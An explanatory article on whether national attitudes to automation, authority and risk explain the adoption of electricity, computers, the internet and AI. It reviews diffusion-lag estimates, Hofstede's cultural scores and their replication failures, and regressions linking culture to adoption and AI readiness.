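# How national technology cultures shaped the spread of electricity, computers, the internet and AI

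## General purpose technologies and national technology cultures

A national technology culture is a set of widely shared attitudes to automation, authority and risk that affect how people in a country treat new technology. Historians, economists and policy writers have used such attitudes to explain why some countries took up electricity, computers and the internet sooner than others, and why governments regulated them so differently. The same explanation now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), but the attitudes people report in surveys match poorly with data on use. In Ipsos' *AI Monitor* (2026), an online survey of 23,532 adults in 32 countries conducted in March and April 2026, 79% of Indian respondents and 33% of French ones said that AI products excited them. Yet Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 47.8% of people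 aged 15 to 64 in France used a generative AI product (software that produces text, images or code on request), compared with 17.6% in India. Rakt (2026), in *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l’IA*, reported a newer Microsoft estimate of 49.6% for France, which put the country fourth in the world.

Some of the mismatch comes from who answered the survey. Ipsos warns that its Indian sample leans towards city dwellers of higher social class. Microsoft scales anonymised usage data to the whole working-age population, correcting for internet access and the market share of different devices. When Pew Research Center asked people how much they had heard about AI, only 14% of Indian adults said a lot, against around half in France. So the Indians who are excited about AI and the Indians who do not use it are probably, to a good extent, different people. This does not explain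 the mismatch in France, where a third of respondents report excitement but nearly half of the working-age population uses AI products.

### What makes a technology general purpose

Electricity, the computer and, on most accounts, AI are general purpose technologies. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in a 1995 paper, from which economists usually draw three properties. The technology is pervasive, meaning that most sectors of the economy can use it, it keeps improving over a long period, and it has "innovational complementarities". This last property means that an advance in the technology makes invention more rewarding in the sectors that use it, and those inventions raise demand for a better version of the technology. For example, cheap household current made it worth designing an electric refrigerator, and refrigerators in millions of kitchens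 made it worth building larger power stations.

The definition of a general purpose technology is not settled. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, attribute only generality and complementarity to the 1995 paper, and scope for improvement to later work by Richard Lipsey and colleagues. They also reject a stricter definition under which a general purpose technology has no substitutes. Electricity would not meet it, since the gas and electricity industries competed hard for the household market in the 1930s. General purpose technologies are also hard to identify early, because they tend to look narrow and specialised at first.

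Cave and colleagues point out that railways and electricity supply needed large investments in track and wires before anyone benefited, whereas firms could buy computers a few at a time. This difference matters for comparing countries. If attitudes influence how a technology spreads, the attitudes of officials, financiers and city councils ought to matter most for an electricity grid, while for computers the relevant people are the thousands of managers and staff who decide separately.

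### Why diffusion matters more than invention

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users. Adoption is one step in that spread, when a single firm or household starts to use the technology and fits it into what it already does. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, stresses in *How do new technologies diffuse?* that adopters rarely copy a technology as it stands. A stock-control system designed for a supermarket chain may need major changes before a corner shop can afford it. The need for adaptation is one reason why an invention by itself does little for an economy.

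The standard example comes from a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David, summarised in the newsletter essay *the dynamo the computer and chatgpt*. David noted that around 1900, some twenty years after the light bulb was invented, only 3% of homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories. He attributes the delay in factories to their layout. A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine, which turned shafts and belts that reached every machine, so builders stacked the floors close around the shafts. At first, owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had stood and kept everything else, which saved some fuel but changed little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them all on one storey, and stop one without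 stopping the rest. This required new buildings, and owners whose old mills still made money had no reason to pull them down, so American factories got most of the benefit only in the 1920s.

David's *Computer and Dynamo* explicitly compared electrification with the computer, whose rapid improvement had so far brought disappointing gains in measured productivity. In his view, economists who worried about this were seeing the computer at a stage equivalent to electrification in 1900. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) then compared American and British electrification in the same years to separate the effects common to such technologies from those specific to one country.

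A technology is invented once, usually in one place, and most countries import it. It then spreads within each country through many separate decisions by owners, workers, householders and officials. If national attitudes have an effect, it is most likely to appear in how the technology spreads.

### Culture, institutions and policy

Arguments about technology cultures often go wrong by using "culture" for everything that differs between countries and has no price, including institutions and policies. Culture consists of beliefs and values that people in a country widely share. Institutions are laws, agencies and ownership rules, such as a licensing authority or a state monopoly on telephone lines. Policy is what a government decides to do with its institutions at a given moment, such as a subsidy, a ban or an order for ten thousand school computers. A new minister can reverse a policy in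 a month. Institutions usually outlast ministers, and most people who explain history by culture assume that culture lasts longer still.

Culture may well have helped build the institutions, but this needs evidence, and institutions can also shape culture. For example, decades of safe flying under strict inspection give people reason to trust both aircraft and inspectors.

Suppose a transport agency has left applications for driverless taxis unanswered for four years. Residents may be afraid of the cars, and the agency's director may know that one death would end her career. Or the agency may have only three engineers and a backlog, or the association of taxi owners may have influence over the minister. A survey showing that the public distrusts driverless cars would not identify the cause, because the public might distrust them in all three cases. The agency's handling of other applications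 would be more useful evidence. An understaffed agency is slow with everything, including a new bus shelter. Lobbying delays only the applications that threaten an established business. Delays caused by fear should depend on how dangerous people think a technology is, whoever profits from it. Even these signs can be unclear, because the causes affect one another. Taxi owners can pay for advertisements about accidents, and an agency short of engineers may miss a fault and so give the public a sound reason to be afraid.

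### Attitudes to automation, authority and risk

Whether people see machines that replace human work as a help or a threat should mainly affect adoption. An employer who expects a strike buys fewer machines, and a worker who expects dismissal has little interest in making the new system run well. These views have a secondary effect through regulation, when workers who fear replacement vote for laws that protect particular jobs.

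Attitudes to authority should affect both the adoption and the regulation of a technology, because they concern how far employees may act without asking, who ought to control a power grid or a communications network, and how readily people accept that control. The direction of the effect is hard to predict. Staff who defer to their superiors may start using a new system as soon as they are told to, while superiors in the same firm may resist any system that lets juniors see the figures and decide for themselves. If the same trait can account for both quick and slow adoption, it explains little unless researchers commit to a direction before looking at the data.

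Attitudes to risk should also affect both regulation and adoption. People who fear uncertain harm may be slower to use a new technology themselves, and may press for rules that require permission before use, where others would accept compensation afterwards. WIPO attributes the slow start of most new technologies partly to potential users waiting to see how early users fare, and a cautious population would presumably wait longer. But WIPO also argues that vehicle inspections, aviation certification and the approval of medicines speed diffusion by giving people reason to trust an unfamiliar product. Strict rules could therefore lead to heavy use in a risk-averse country.

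An attitude that mattered for one technology does not necessarily matter for the next. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) point out in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* that economists have concentrated on what these technologies share, above all each firm's cost of reworking its processes, and have neglected the distinct benefit of each one. For example, steam supplied power, while the internet made communication easier. Fear of being replaced by machines is obviously relevant to factory robots, but much less so to telephones.

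### The rival explanations

The simplest alternative to culture as an explanation is income, along with the infrastructure and devices it pays for. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's measure of AI use, applied it to 147 economies and found that it correlates strongly with GDP. Microsoft's figures for early 2026 show that 27.5% of the working-age population used AI in the richer countries of the Global North, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. Microsoft attributes the gap to limited electricity, connectivity and digital skills. Internet access reaches 90.1% of people in the North and 65.7% in the South. A rough division of use by access suggests that about 31% of connected people in the North use AI and about 23% in the South, so access accounts for a large part of the gap but not all of it.

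India is an awkward case for this explanation. It is well behind France in generative AI use, but WIPO, drawing on research that uses the United States as its benchmark, lists it among several middle-income countries where use is far higher than GDP, electricity consumption or search-engine traffic would predict. Indian enthusiasm for the technology could explain the difference, but so could practical conditions. Many AI tools are free and run on phones that people already own, and most work best in English, which many educated Indians read.

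A second group of writers stresses skills. WIPO uses the economists' term "absorptive capacity" for the ability to understand, adapt and apply knowledge from elsewhere, which depends on schooling, technical training and research institutions. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding bases his theory of great-power competition on how widely such skills are spread, especially in engineering. The explanation fits David's factories, where owners needed people who could redesign a plant around small motors. It also overlaps with income, since rich countries can pay for more training.

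Other explanations focus on institutions and policy. WIPO's account of why technologies spread unevenly includes standards for voltage or railway gauge, competition between suppliers, the terms of patents and public spending on networks. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the lead of countries such as France to early investment in digital infrastructure, AI training and government use of AI. Because this explanation is based on the top-ranked countries, testing it would also require knowing how many lower-ranked countries made similar investments.

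In *The Wealth and Poverty of Nations* (1998), the historian David Landes argued that culture was the main reason some countries grew rich, and pointed to habits such as hard work, thrift and openness to foreign techniques. Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, makes a narrower argument in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). He argues that between about 1500 and 1700 a small network of educated Europeans came to believe that knowledge of nature could and should improve material life, and that this belief prepared the way for the Industrial Revolution. His theory mainly concerns the origins of sustained invention, and is less useful for explaining why two countries that can buy the same machine adopt it at different speeds.

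Robert Atkinson applies the cultural explanation to the present. He founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster innovation, and made his case in two 2026 essays, ITIF's *American Culture and the Decline of the Digital Spirit*. He defines culture as the "overarching narratives and shared views held by society", above all by its university-educated elite. He models his argument on Martin Wiener's history of England. In Wiener's account, England industrialised first, but English culture never fully accepted industry. Landed society absorbed successful manufacturers, who bought country estates, and later civil servants, economists and politicians ranked stability above growth. Atkinson sees the same turn in the United States since about 2011, when, in his view, educated opinion went from admiring digital technology to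 attacking it. He expects this change to slow the country both by making business leaders doubt themselves and by leading legislators to compete to restrict AI.

The English half of the argument rests largely on quotations from prominent people. Atkinson cites John Ruskin's contempt for industry and Rudyard Kipling's refusal to install a telephone, but these are weak evidence of what mill owners thought. The timing is also a problem, because several of the hostile remarks in the ITIF essays date from the 1820s to the 1850s, when British industry led the world, and Atkinson has Britain still leading in manufacturing in the 1880s. The attitude may have taken half a century to harm British industry, but then a change of mood in America in 2011 could not have had much effect yet. Atkinson presents Britain's lower income today as the result, but it has many other possible causes.

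Atkinson also writes that Canada, Britain, Australia and most of Europe may be more hostile to digital technology than the United States. Microsoft estimated AI use in early 2026 at 42.2% in Britain, 39.5% in Australia, 37.3% in Canada and 31.3% in the United States. Atkinson's thesis could still hold, because he is concerned with productivity, which a count of chatbot users does not measure. But the estimates are much harder to reconcile with the simpler belief that a sceptical elite keeps the public from using a technology.

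## Measuring how early and how deeply a country takes up a technology

Counting users is the oldest way to measure diffusion. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches traced the spread of hybrid corn seed across the American Midwest and found that its share of the corn acreage rose slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levelled off, forming a stretched S on a chart. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014), a survey of this research, lists studies that found the same curve in the adoption of a new antibiotic by doctors in four American cities and of 22 machines and processes in British factories.

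### The logistic curve

The usual formula for the S is the logistic function:

L(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

L(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted the technology by year t, and e is the constant, about 2.718. K is the ceiling, the share that adopts in the long run. A larger b means faster adoption and a steeper curve. Changing a shifts the whole curve earlier or later without changing its shape. Adoption grows fastest when it reaches half the ceiling, K/2, in year −a/b. If K is 80%, a is −5 and b is 0.5, the share is 6% in year 5, 40% in year 10 and 74% in year 15.

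National attitudes could in principle affect any of the three numbers. Widespread caution might move the curve later or flatten it, and a group that refuses the technology would lower the ceiling. But a curve that fits well does not reveal the cause. Comin and Mestieri describe several theories that all produce an S-shaped curve. In one, people learn about a technology only from those who already use it. In another, firms differ in what adoption would cost or earn them, so they adopt at different times. In others, late adopters copy early ones, or a technology becomes socially acceptable as more people use it. Only the last is close to a cultural explanation.

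### What a count of adopters leaves out

By share of adopters, a company with one computer counts the same as a company with a computer on every desk, which can hide large differences in use. Comin and Mestieri cite Gregory Clark's finding that around 1910 most of the productivity gap between different countries' cotton mills came from how intensively the mills used their spindles and looms, which nearly all of them had.

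Surveys of technology use by individual firms are rare, and almost none cover many countries over many decades. Comin and Bart Hobijn therefore used national totals to build the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) dataset. It covers 104 technologies in more than 150 countries over two centuries, and it measures each technology relative to the size of the country, for example in kilowatt-hours of electricity or number of computers per head. For bank cards, the measure is card transactions per head, which equals the share of people who hold a card multiplied by the number of transactions per holder. A single figure therefore combines how many people use a technology with how much they use it.

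Measures of the amount of a technology per head often do not follow an S-curve. Comin, Hobijn and Emilie Rovito fitted a logistic curve separately to each technology in each country, and it described the data badly in 2,084 of the 3,921 cases they could judge, or 53%. The most common problem was that a logistic curve levels off at a ceiling. The share of households with a television cannot exceed 100%, but the number of televisions per head can keep rising as households buy second sets.

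A simple alternative is to count how many years earlier the United States reached another country's level of use. Uruguay's electricity output per head in 1990 matched that of the United States in 1949, a "usage lag" of 41 years. Spain in 2002 had about as many personal computers per head as the United States in 1989, a lag of 13 years. These figures are easy to grasp, but different histories can produce the same lag. Uruguay might have started late and caught up part of the way, or started early and never used much electricity.

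### Separating a late start from low use

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, worked out how to tell a late start from low use, and Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method. They plot the logarithm of a technology's use over time, country by country. The curves look like copies of one curve that someone has moved to the right by various distances and down by various distances. A move to the right means that the country started later. A move down means that it uses the technology less at every stage. In simplified form, the equation for one technology in one country is:

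log of use = c + log of GDP + b₂t + b₃ × [0.3 × ln(t − T − D) − 0.7 × log of GDP per head]

T is the year of invention, and D is the adoption lag, the number of years between the invention and its first use in the country. The constant c sets the height of the curve. GDP appears because larger economies buy more of everything, and GDP per head because higher wages make the technology's products more expensive. The trend b₂ and the curvature b₃ are specific to the technology and the same in every country. The values 0.3 and 0.7 come from other economists' work on profit margins and labour's share of income.

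The lag D is inside a logarithm, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. It rises by 0.69 between the fifth and tenth years after a technology arrives, but by only 0.10 between the fiftieth and fifty-fifth. Once income is accounted for, a curve that is still steep and bending therefore indicates a recent arrival, and a nearly straight one indicates an early arrival. Comin and Hobijn show this with the tonnage of steam and motor ships. The American curve was already flat early in the data, which implies a start in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. Argentina's was steeper, implying 1868, and Japan's was steeper still, implying 1901. These dates are estimated entirely from the bend in the curve, and for some countries the estimate falls a few years before the invention.

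The economists estimate b₂ and b₃ from the countries with the longest and best records. Comin and Hobijn use only the United States, while Comin and Mestieri use the United States, Britain and France. They keep these values fixed while estimating D and c for every other country. To measure intensity of use, they remove from c the part that a late start explains and compare the result with the average for 17 rich countries, mostly Western but including Japan.

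These measurements depend on the curvature being the same in every country. When Comin and Mestieri let it vary by country, they could not statistically distinguish a country's curvature from the shared value in 94% of cases, and the new lags had a correlation above 0.9 with the old ones. Their main finding was that over two centuries, lags in poorer countries had shrunk towards those in rich ones, while the gap in intensity had widened. In their model, these two trends reproduce about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000.

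### The 2026 estimates

WIPO economists Carsten Fink, Mercedes Menéndez and Julio Raffo repeated the exercise in 2026 in the agency's Working Paper 91. They covered 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding electric cars, solar and wind power and three generations of mobile network. The overall average lag was 41 years. The table gives their results for three general purpose technologies.

| Technology | Countries with usable estimates | Mean adoption lag (years) | Spread of lags (standard deviation, years) | Mean log intensity | Intensity as a percentage of advanced economies |
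|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 73 | 49 | 21 | −0.77 | 46% |
| Personal computers | 63 | 14 | 2 | −0.70 | 50% |
| Internet | 43 | 6 | 4 | −0.83 | 44% |

Raising e to the power of a log intensity converts it to a percentage. For electricity, e^−0.77 is 0.46, so the average country's intensity is 46% of the advanced economies'. This figure is an index from the model, which already allows for national output and wages, and not a ratio of kilowatt-hours per head.

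The WIPO economists describe such averages as the position of developing economies, but the averages also include the advanced economies, whose mean is zero by construction. This makes developing economies look closer to the advanced ones than they are. If all 17 advanced economies are among the 73 countries with an estimate for electricity, the mean for the other 56 is about −1.0, or 37%. A regression later in the paper that separates the two groups gives developing economies 44% across all technologies, compared with 53% in the paper's summary.

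The paper's most hopeful result is that the gap in intensity seems to be closing for technologies that appeared after 1990, with developing economies at 135% of the advanced level for 4G. But the only technologies in this group are 2G, 3G and 4G, and the data for all three count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, regardless of whether they own a phone or how much they use it. The data therefore measure what network operators have built.

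### How much of the variation could be cultural

The WIPO economists also treat each lag as the sum of a number for the technology, a number for the country and a remainder. The country's number is how many years early or late it tends to adopt technologies, from steamships to mobile phones. Each taken alone, the country numbers account for 27.7% of the variation in lags and the technology numbers account for 58.1%.

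Country and technology effects together account for 71.7% of the variation. This is less than the sum of their separate shares because the two overlap, since the data cover different technologies in different countries. A country with estimates only for recent inventions would seem quick even if it were typical. With both effects in the calculation, 13.6% of the variation is attributable only to countries and 43.9% only to technologies. The economists' table therefore implies an overlap of 71.7 − 13.6 − 43.9, or about 14%. They mistakenly give the overlap as 28%, which is the share that neither countries nor technologies explain.

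Given these shares, a stable national culture that affected every technology in the same way could explain at most about 28% of the variation in lags, and only if the whole overlap were attributed to it. Without the overlap, the limit is about 14%. Either figure would include the effects of income, schooling, geography and institutions, which also differ between countries for generations. The 44% attributed to technologies alone comes from differences that are the same in every country, so no national trait can explain it.

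The unexplained 28% would include an attitude to one technology, such as a dislike of the telephone in a country that adopted railways early. It would also include a general trait that speeds up the adoption of one technology and slows another, as deference to superiors might. Culture could therefore explain part of the remainder, but wars, tariffs, accidents of timing and estimation errors also contribute to it, and the decomposition cannot separate these causes.

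The calculation is in years, so old technologies with long lags get most of the weight. The standard deviation of the adoption lag across countries was 61 years for steam and motor ships but two years for personal computers. Countries therefore differed little in when they started using personal computers, whatever the cause.

National culture could play a larger part in how deeply a country uses a technology than in how early it adopts it. In *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Mestieri attributed 43% of the variation in intensity of use to differences between countries and 33% to differences between technologies, with 23% unexplained. The 43% would include the effects of taxes on machinery, the price of capital goods and the cost of learning to use a technology, which the economists did not try to separate. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You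 Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next, which favours broad causes over attitudes to particular technologies. Either general prosperity or a general openness to new things would produce that pattern.

All these shares come from samples of countries with enormous differences in income. Among a dozen countries of similar wealth, adoption would vary much less, and culture could account for a larger share of that variation.

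### Gaps in the evidence

Only 1,275 of WIPO's 2,233 pairs of country and technology, or 57%, gave plausible and precise estimates. WIPO's economists discarded any lag that put adoption more than ten years before the invention, and any that was not statistically significant. Comin and Hobijn, who dropped about a third of their own pairs, give three reasons why estimates fail. Some records are too noisy to show the curve's bend. Others begin long after the technology arrived, when the curve is already nearly straight. In some African countries, decolonisation or civil war bent the curve the wrong way.

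The losses vary by technology. WIPO's economists kept 63 of 64 pairs for personal computers but only 73 of 118 for electricity, 49 of 139 for the telephone and 23 of 110 for 2G. Even before these losses, the dataset covered about 30 technologies in the average advanced economy and 12 in the average African one. Comin and Hobijn suspect that this makes poor countries look quicker to adopt than they were, because the missing technologies are mostly old ones with long lags.

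The method also gives each country a single lag and intensity for each technology over the whole period. If a country's mood turned against a technology halfway through, as Atkinson believes happened in the United States, the change could show up only as a poor fit. Similarly, Japan's shipping curve fits very badly because the Second World War destroyed almost its entire merchant fleet.

### Three meanings of "fastest"

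People who call a country the fastest adopter may mean that it started earliest, that it uses the technology most, or that its use is growing most quickly. These measures can rank countries differently. In the steamship estimates, Argentina started about 33 years before Japan, but Japan had greater tonnage and a steeper curve. The United States started before either and had the flattest curve. Latecomers often lead on growth simply because growth is quickest soon after a technology arrives.

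These attitudes could affect each of the three measures differently. Caution might delay the start, for example, but raise the eventual level by producing strict safety rules that win people's trust. So a study that finds cautious countries behind on one measure has not shown that they are behind on the others.

Countries hardly differ in when they started using generative AI. WIPO reports that people in virtually every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022, and its economists left the technology out of their estimates because its history is too short. Microsoft's AI user share, which put France well ahead of India, measures the level of adoption. It has the same weakness as a count of adopters, because someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who uses it all day.

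Rankings by growth also depend on whether growth is measured in percentage points or relative to the starting share. If one country's share of users rises from 45% to 50% in a year while another's rises from 10% to 14%, the first gains more percentage points (5 versus 4), but the second has the higher relative growth (40% versus 11%).

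## How cultural values are scored and linked to adoption

To test whether attitudes explain any of these differences in lag and intensity, researchers need to score each country's attitudes. Most use the scores of Geert Hofstede (1928–2020), a Dutch social psychologist who surveyed the staff of IBM's subsidiaries between 1967 and 1973. He collected questionnaires from 116,000 employees in 72 countries, according to *The Correlation between Hofstede’s Cultural Dimensions and COVID-19 Data*. According to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, the questions covered employees' job satisfaction, the stress they felt, the type of manager they preferred and personal details such as years of education.

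### Hofstede's six dimensions

Hofstede derived four dimensions of national culture from the IBM answers, and he and his colleagues later added long-term orientation and indulgence. Each country has a score on each dimension, usually between 0 and 100.

- Power distance: how far people accept unequal power as normal.
- Uncertainty avoidance: how uncomfortable people are with unclear or unpredictable situations.
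- Individualism: how far people expect to look after only themselves and their immediate family.
- Masculinity: how strongly a society prefers achievement, assertiveness and material success to cooperation and quality of life.
- Long-term orientation: how far a society encourages thrift and education as preparation for the future.
- Indulgence: how freely people may act on the desire to enjoy life.

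Power distance and uncertainty avoidance roughly match attitudes to authority and risk. None of the six measures attitudes to automation.

A dimension's name can be only loosely related to the survey questions behind it. *Religiosity, neutrality, fairness, skepticism, and societal tranquility* explains that Hofstede built uncertainty avoidance around a question about how often employees felt nervous or tense at work. He chose that question on theoretical grounds and then searched the survey for others whose answers correlated with it. For individualism and masculinity, he took 14 questions about work goals and used factor analysis to look for groups whose answers rose and fell together. A high uncertainty avoidance score was therefore originally a sign of anxiety at work, and linking it to fear of new machines requires a further argument.

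Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, describe the current questionnaire, which Hofstede and Michael Minkov published in 2013. Its formula for power distance amounts to:

power distance = 35 × (m₇ − m₂) + 25 × (m₂₀ − m₂₃) + constant

Each m is a country's average answer to a question on a scale from 1 to 5. For m₇, people rate how important it is that their boss consults them, and for m₂, how important it is to have a boss they respect, with 1 meaning "of utmost importance". For m₂₀, they report how often subordinates fear to contradict the boss, from 1 for never to 5 for always. For m₂₃, they rate whether a company should avoid giving anyone two bosses, with 1 meaning strong agreement. The constant only shifts all the scores into a convenient range. If a country's averages are 2.2, 1.7, 3.1 and 2.5 in that order, its score before the constant is 17.5 + 15 = 32.5.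 Raising m₂₀ from 3.1 to 3.5 would add 10 points, about half a standard deviation across countries.

Gerlach and Eriksson asked 22,863 people in 57 countries, about four fifths of them students, the questions for individualism, power distance and indulgence. Their country scores correlated with the published ones at only 0.23, 0.17 and 0.28 respectively, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Answers to the four questions for each dimension also did not vary together. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this, should exceed 0.7, but it was 0.04 for individualism and −0.71 for power distance.

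This does not show that the scores from the IBM surveys were wrong, since the questions have changed several times, students are not IBM staff, and national cultures may have changed. But if the type of respondent matters this much, the old scores may describe IBM staff better than countries, and if cultures have changed, the scores are out of date. Gerlach and Eriksson also cite a meta-analysis by Vas Taras and colleagues, which found that replications matched Hofstede's country differences fairly closely but the match had weakened over time.

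*Validation of the Cultural Values Scale (CV Scale) in Uganda* cites work by Minkov and Anneli Kaasa in support of the validity of Hofstede's dimensions. However, the same two researchers failed to reproduce masculinity and uncertainty avoidance in a large study that Gerlach and Eriksson mention. The failure on uncertainty avoidance matters most here, because it is the dimension that writers on technology most often use for attitudes to risk.

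### The World Values Survey

The main alternative is the World Values Survey, which has interviewed nationally representative samples in seven waves since the 1980s. Its respondents include farmers, pensioners and the unemployed, who were not covered by IBM's employee questionnaires. Researchers can use it to follow a country over time and to compare individuals within it.

Some of its questions are also closer to the attitudes at issue. To measure generalised trust, interviewers ask whether most people can be trusted. They also ask whether more emphasis on technology, or greater respect for authority, would be a good thing. The disadvantage is that each measure depends heavily on a single question, which people may understand differently. "Most people" might mean fellow villagers to one respondent and strangers in a capital city to another.

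### The culture regression

With scores in hand, researchers usually run a regression, which finds the weights that let a set of country characteristics predict adoption as closely as possible. The standard form is:

adoption = α + β₁(power distance) + β₂(uncertainty avoidance) + … + β₆(indulgence) + γ₁ log(income per head) + γ₂(schooling) + ε

Each country supplies one row of data. β₁ is the expected difference in adoption between two countries when one scores a point higher on power distance and both have the same income, schooling and other cultural scores. If adoption is measured in computers per 100 people and β₂ is −0.2, a country that scores 30 points higher on uncertainty avoidance than an otherwise similar one is expected to have six fewer computers per 100 people. γ₁ and γ₂ are the corresponding differences for the logarithm of income and for schooling. α is the predicted adoption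 when all the predictors are zero, and ε is the part of a country's adoption that the formula doesn't predict, perhaps because of its tariffs or its telephone monopoly.

β₁ measures the effect of culture only if nothing in ε is correlated with power distance. If countries with high power distance also tended to have telephone monopolies, β₁ would include the effect of the monopolies. Adding monopoly to the formula would solve this, unless deference to authority caused the monopolies. In that case, adding it would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

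Income raises the same difficulty. The economists Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Gérard Roland have linked individualism to innovation and long-run growth. If they are right, a regression that holds income constant understates individualism's effect on adoption, because it excludes the part that comes through income. Leaving income out will usually overstate the effect, because richer countries can buy more technology whatever their culture. Statistics alone cannot show how much of a country's wealth is due to its culture.

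### Computers and consumer goods

Erumban and De Jong (2006), in *Cross-country differences in ICT adoption*, compared Hofstede's scores with the average share of GDP that 42 countries spent on information and communication technology (ICT) and the number of computers per head in 49 countries. Most of the dimensions mattered for both outcomes. Countries with high power distance or uncertainty avoidance adopted less, and these two dimensions seemed the most important. The results held after allowing for income and education. Both outcomes measure how much countries used the technology, not when they started, and the diffusion data also leave more room for culture to explain differences in use than in timing.

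A new product usually sells poorly for some years before sales jump. In *The International Takeoff of New Products* (2003), Gerard Tellis, Stefan Stremersch and Eden Yin dated this take-off for 137 launches, each of one type of product in one of 16 European countries. They then used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a product takes off in a given year if it has not already done so. Products took off six years after launch on average, and almost twice as fast in Scandinavia as around the Mediterranean. Culture explained part of the difference between countries, and products took off sooner where uncertainty avoidance was low. The effects of economic factors were neither strong nor robust.

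The European result is plausible partly because the countries had fairly similar incomes, so income can explain less of it. But the 137 launches come from only 16 national cultures, and the contrast is largely between north and south. Scandinavian and Mediterranean countries also differ in religion, climate and how shops and households are organised, and any of these could affect how soon people buy a dishwasher.

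Kalu (2019), in *The impact of ICT-diffusion on government effectiveness*, covered more countries than Erumban and De Jong and reached nearly the opposite result. In data for 89 countries from 2000 to 2015, economic development explained ICT diffusion, and long-term orientation was the only cultural score that helped. Indulgence was negatively associated with government effectiveness, and the other four dimensions, including power distance and uncertainty avoidance, were insignificant in every regression. Kalu concludes that the literature may have overstated the effect of culture. The fifteen years of data add little information about culture itself, because each country has one fixed score for the whole period. But they cover the years when computers and the internet reached many poorer countries, and attitudes that seemed to matter when only some countries could afford computers may have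 mattered less afterwards.

### Ancestral distance from the leading country

Spolaore and Wacziarg (2011) did not use questionnaires in *Long-Term Barriers to the International Diffusion of Innovations*. They argue that populations that separated long ago have drifted apart in habits, beliefs, customs and appearance, and that these differences make it harder for them to learn from one another. In their account, a population is at a disadvantage because it differs from the current technological leader, even if neither culture is better suited to technology.

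To measure the separation, they used genetic distance, which compares how common different versions of a gene are in two populations. The genes they used are neutral, meaning that they change at random and bring no advantage, so the differences act as a clock that shows roughly how long ago two populations had common ancestors. The data cover 120 gene locations in 42 populations, which the economists matched to countries by ethnic composition. The regression for each technology is:

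|Tᵢ − Tⱼ| = β₀ + β₁|Gᵢ − Gⱼ| + geographic controls + ε

T is a country's use of the technology per head, and G is its genetic distance from the United States, the assumed leader. The theory predicts a gap in use between two countries only when their G values differ. If one country is 0.02 from the United States and two others are each 0.10 away, it predicts a gap between the first country and each of the other two, but none between those two, even if they are genetically very far from each other.

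For the 1990s, β₁ was positive for all 33 technologies the economists examined, including tractors, telephones and electricity output, and significant at the 10% level for 22. For those 22, when the difference in distance between a pair of countries was one standard deviation larger, the gap in use was about 8% to 24% of a standard deviation larger. When they added the direct distance between the two countries, distance relative to the leader was more significant in 17 of the 22, which supports the idea of a barrier between learners and the leader. They also found an effect in data for 1500, measuring distance from the English. Those data are useful because they predate the mass migrations to the Americas, which technology might have influenced.

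The controls cover distance, latitude, longitude, shared borders and seas, and whether a country is an island or landlocked. They omit income, schooling and institutions, which Spolaore and Wacziarg regard as possible channels for the effect. β₁ therefore includes every route by which ancestry might matter, and they leave open whether the obstacle is distrust, poor communication or ill-suited customs. Discrimination by the leading country's firms could also produce the effect. Ancestral distance does not measure whether a population fears machines or obeys its superiors.

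The barrier also seems to have weakened over time. Spolaore and Wacziarg (2018), in *Ancestry and development*, repeated the work on income per head with new genetic data and found that the effect peaked between 1870 and 1913 and then fell steeply. This fits the evidence that adoption lags in poorer countries have shrunk towards those in rich ones. If so, ancestry should matter less for a technology of the 2020s than it did for the telegraph.

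### Culture and AI

Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues (2026), in *The association between national culture and AI readiness*, compared Hofstede's scores for 61 countries with the 2024 edition of an index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. The index rates how ready governments are to use AI in public services, based on 40 indicators covering government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. Taken separately, individualism (0.55) and long-term orientation (0.47) correlated with higher readiness, while power distance (−0.38) and uncertainty avoidance (−0.31) correlated with lower readiness.

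When the researchers put all six dimensions into one regression, the apparent effect of power distance disappeared (its coefficient was 0.003), and uncertainty avoidance fell just short of significance. Individualism and long-term orientation remained significant. Each additional point of score was associated with 0.224 more readiness points for individualism and 0.271 more for long-term orientation. Together, the six scores accounted for 55% of the variation in readiness, or 50% after correcting for the number of scores.

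The regression does not include income, which matters a great deal because the index counts a country's technology firms and infrastructure. Suppose, for illustration, that individualism had no effect, that a doubling of income added five readiness points, and that countries 24 points more individualist (one standard deviation) were on average twice as rich. The regression would then give individualism a coefficient of 5 ÷ 24, or about 0.21, close to the 0.224 that Komatsu and colleagues report. They suggest adding GDP, digital infrastructure and education in future work.

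The examples from Komatsu and colleagues also show that a single trait determines little. The United States scores 71 points higher than Singapore on individualism, which adds about 16 readiness points by their coefficients, but 46 points lower on long-term orientation, which subtracts about 12. The two countries rank first and second. There may be two cultural routes to readiness, as Komatsu and colleagues suggest, but both countries are also rich, which could help explain their ranking.

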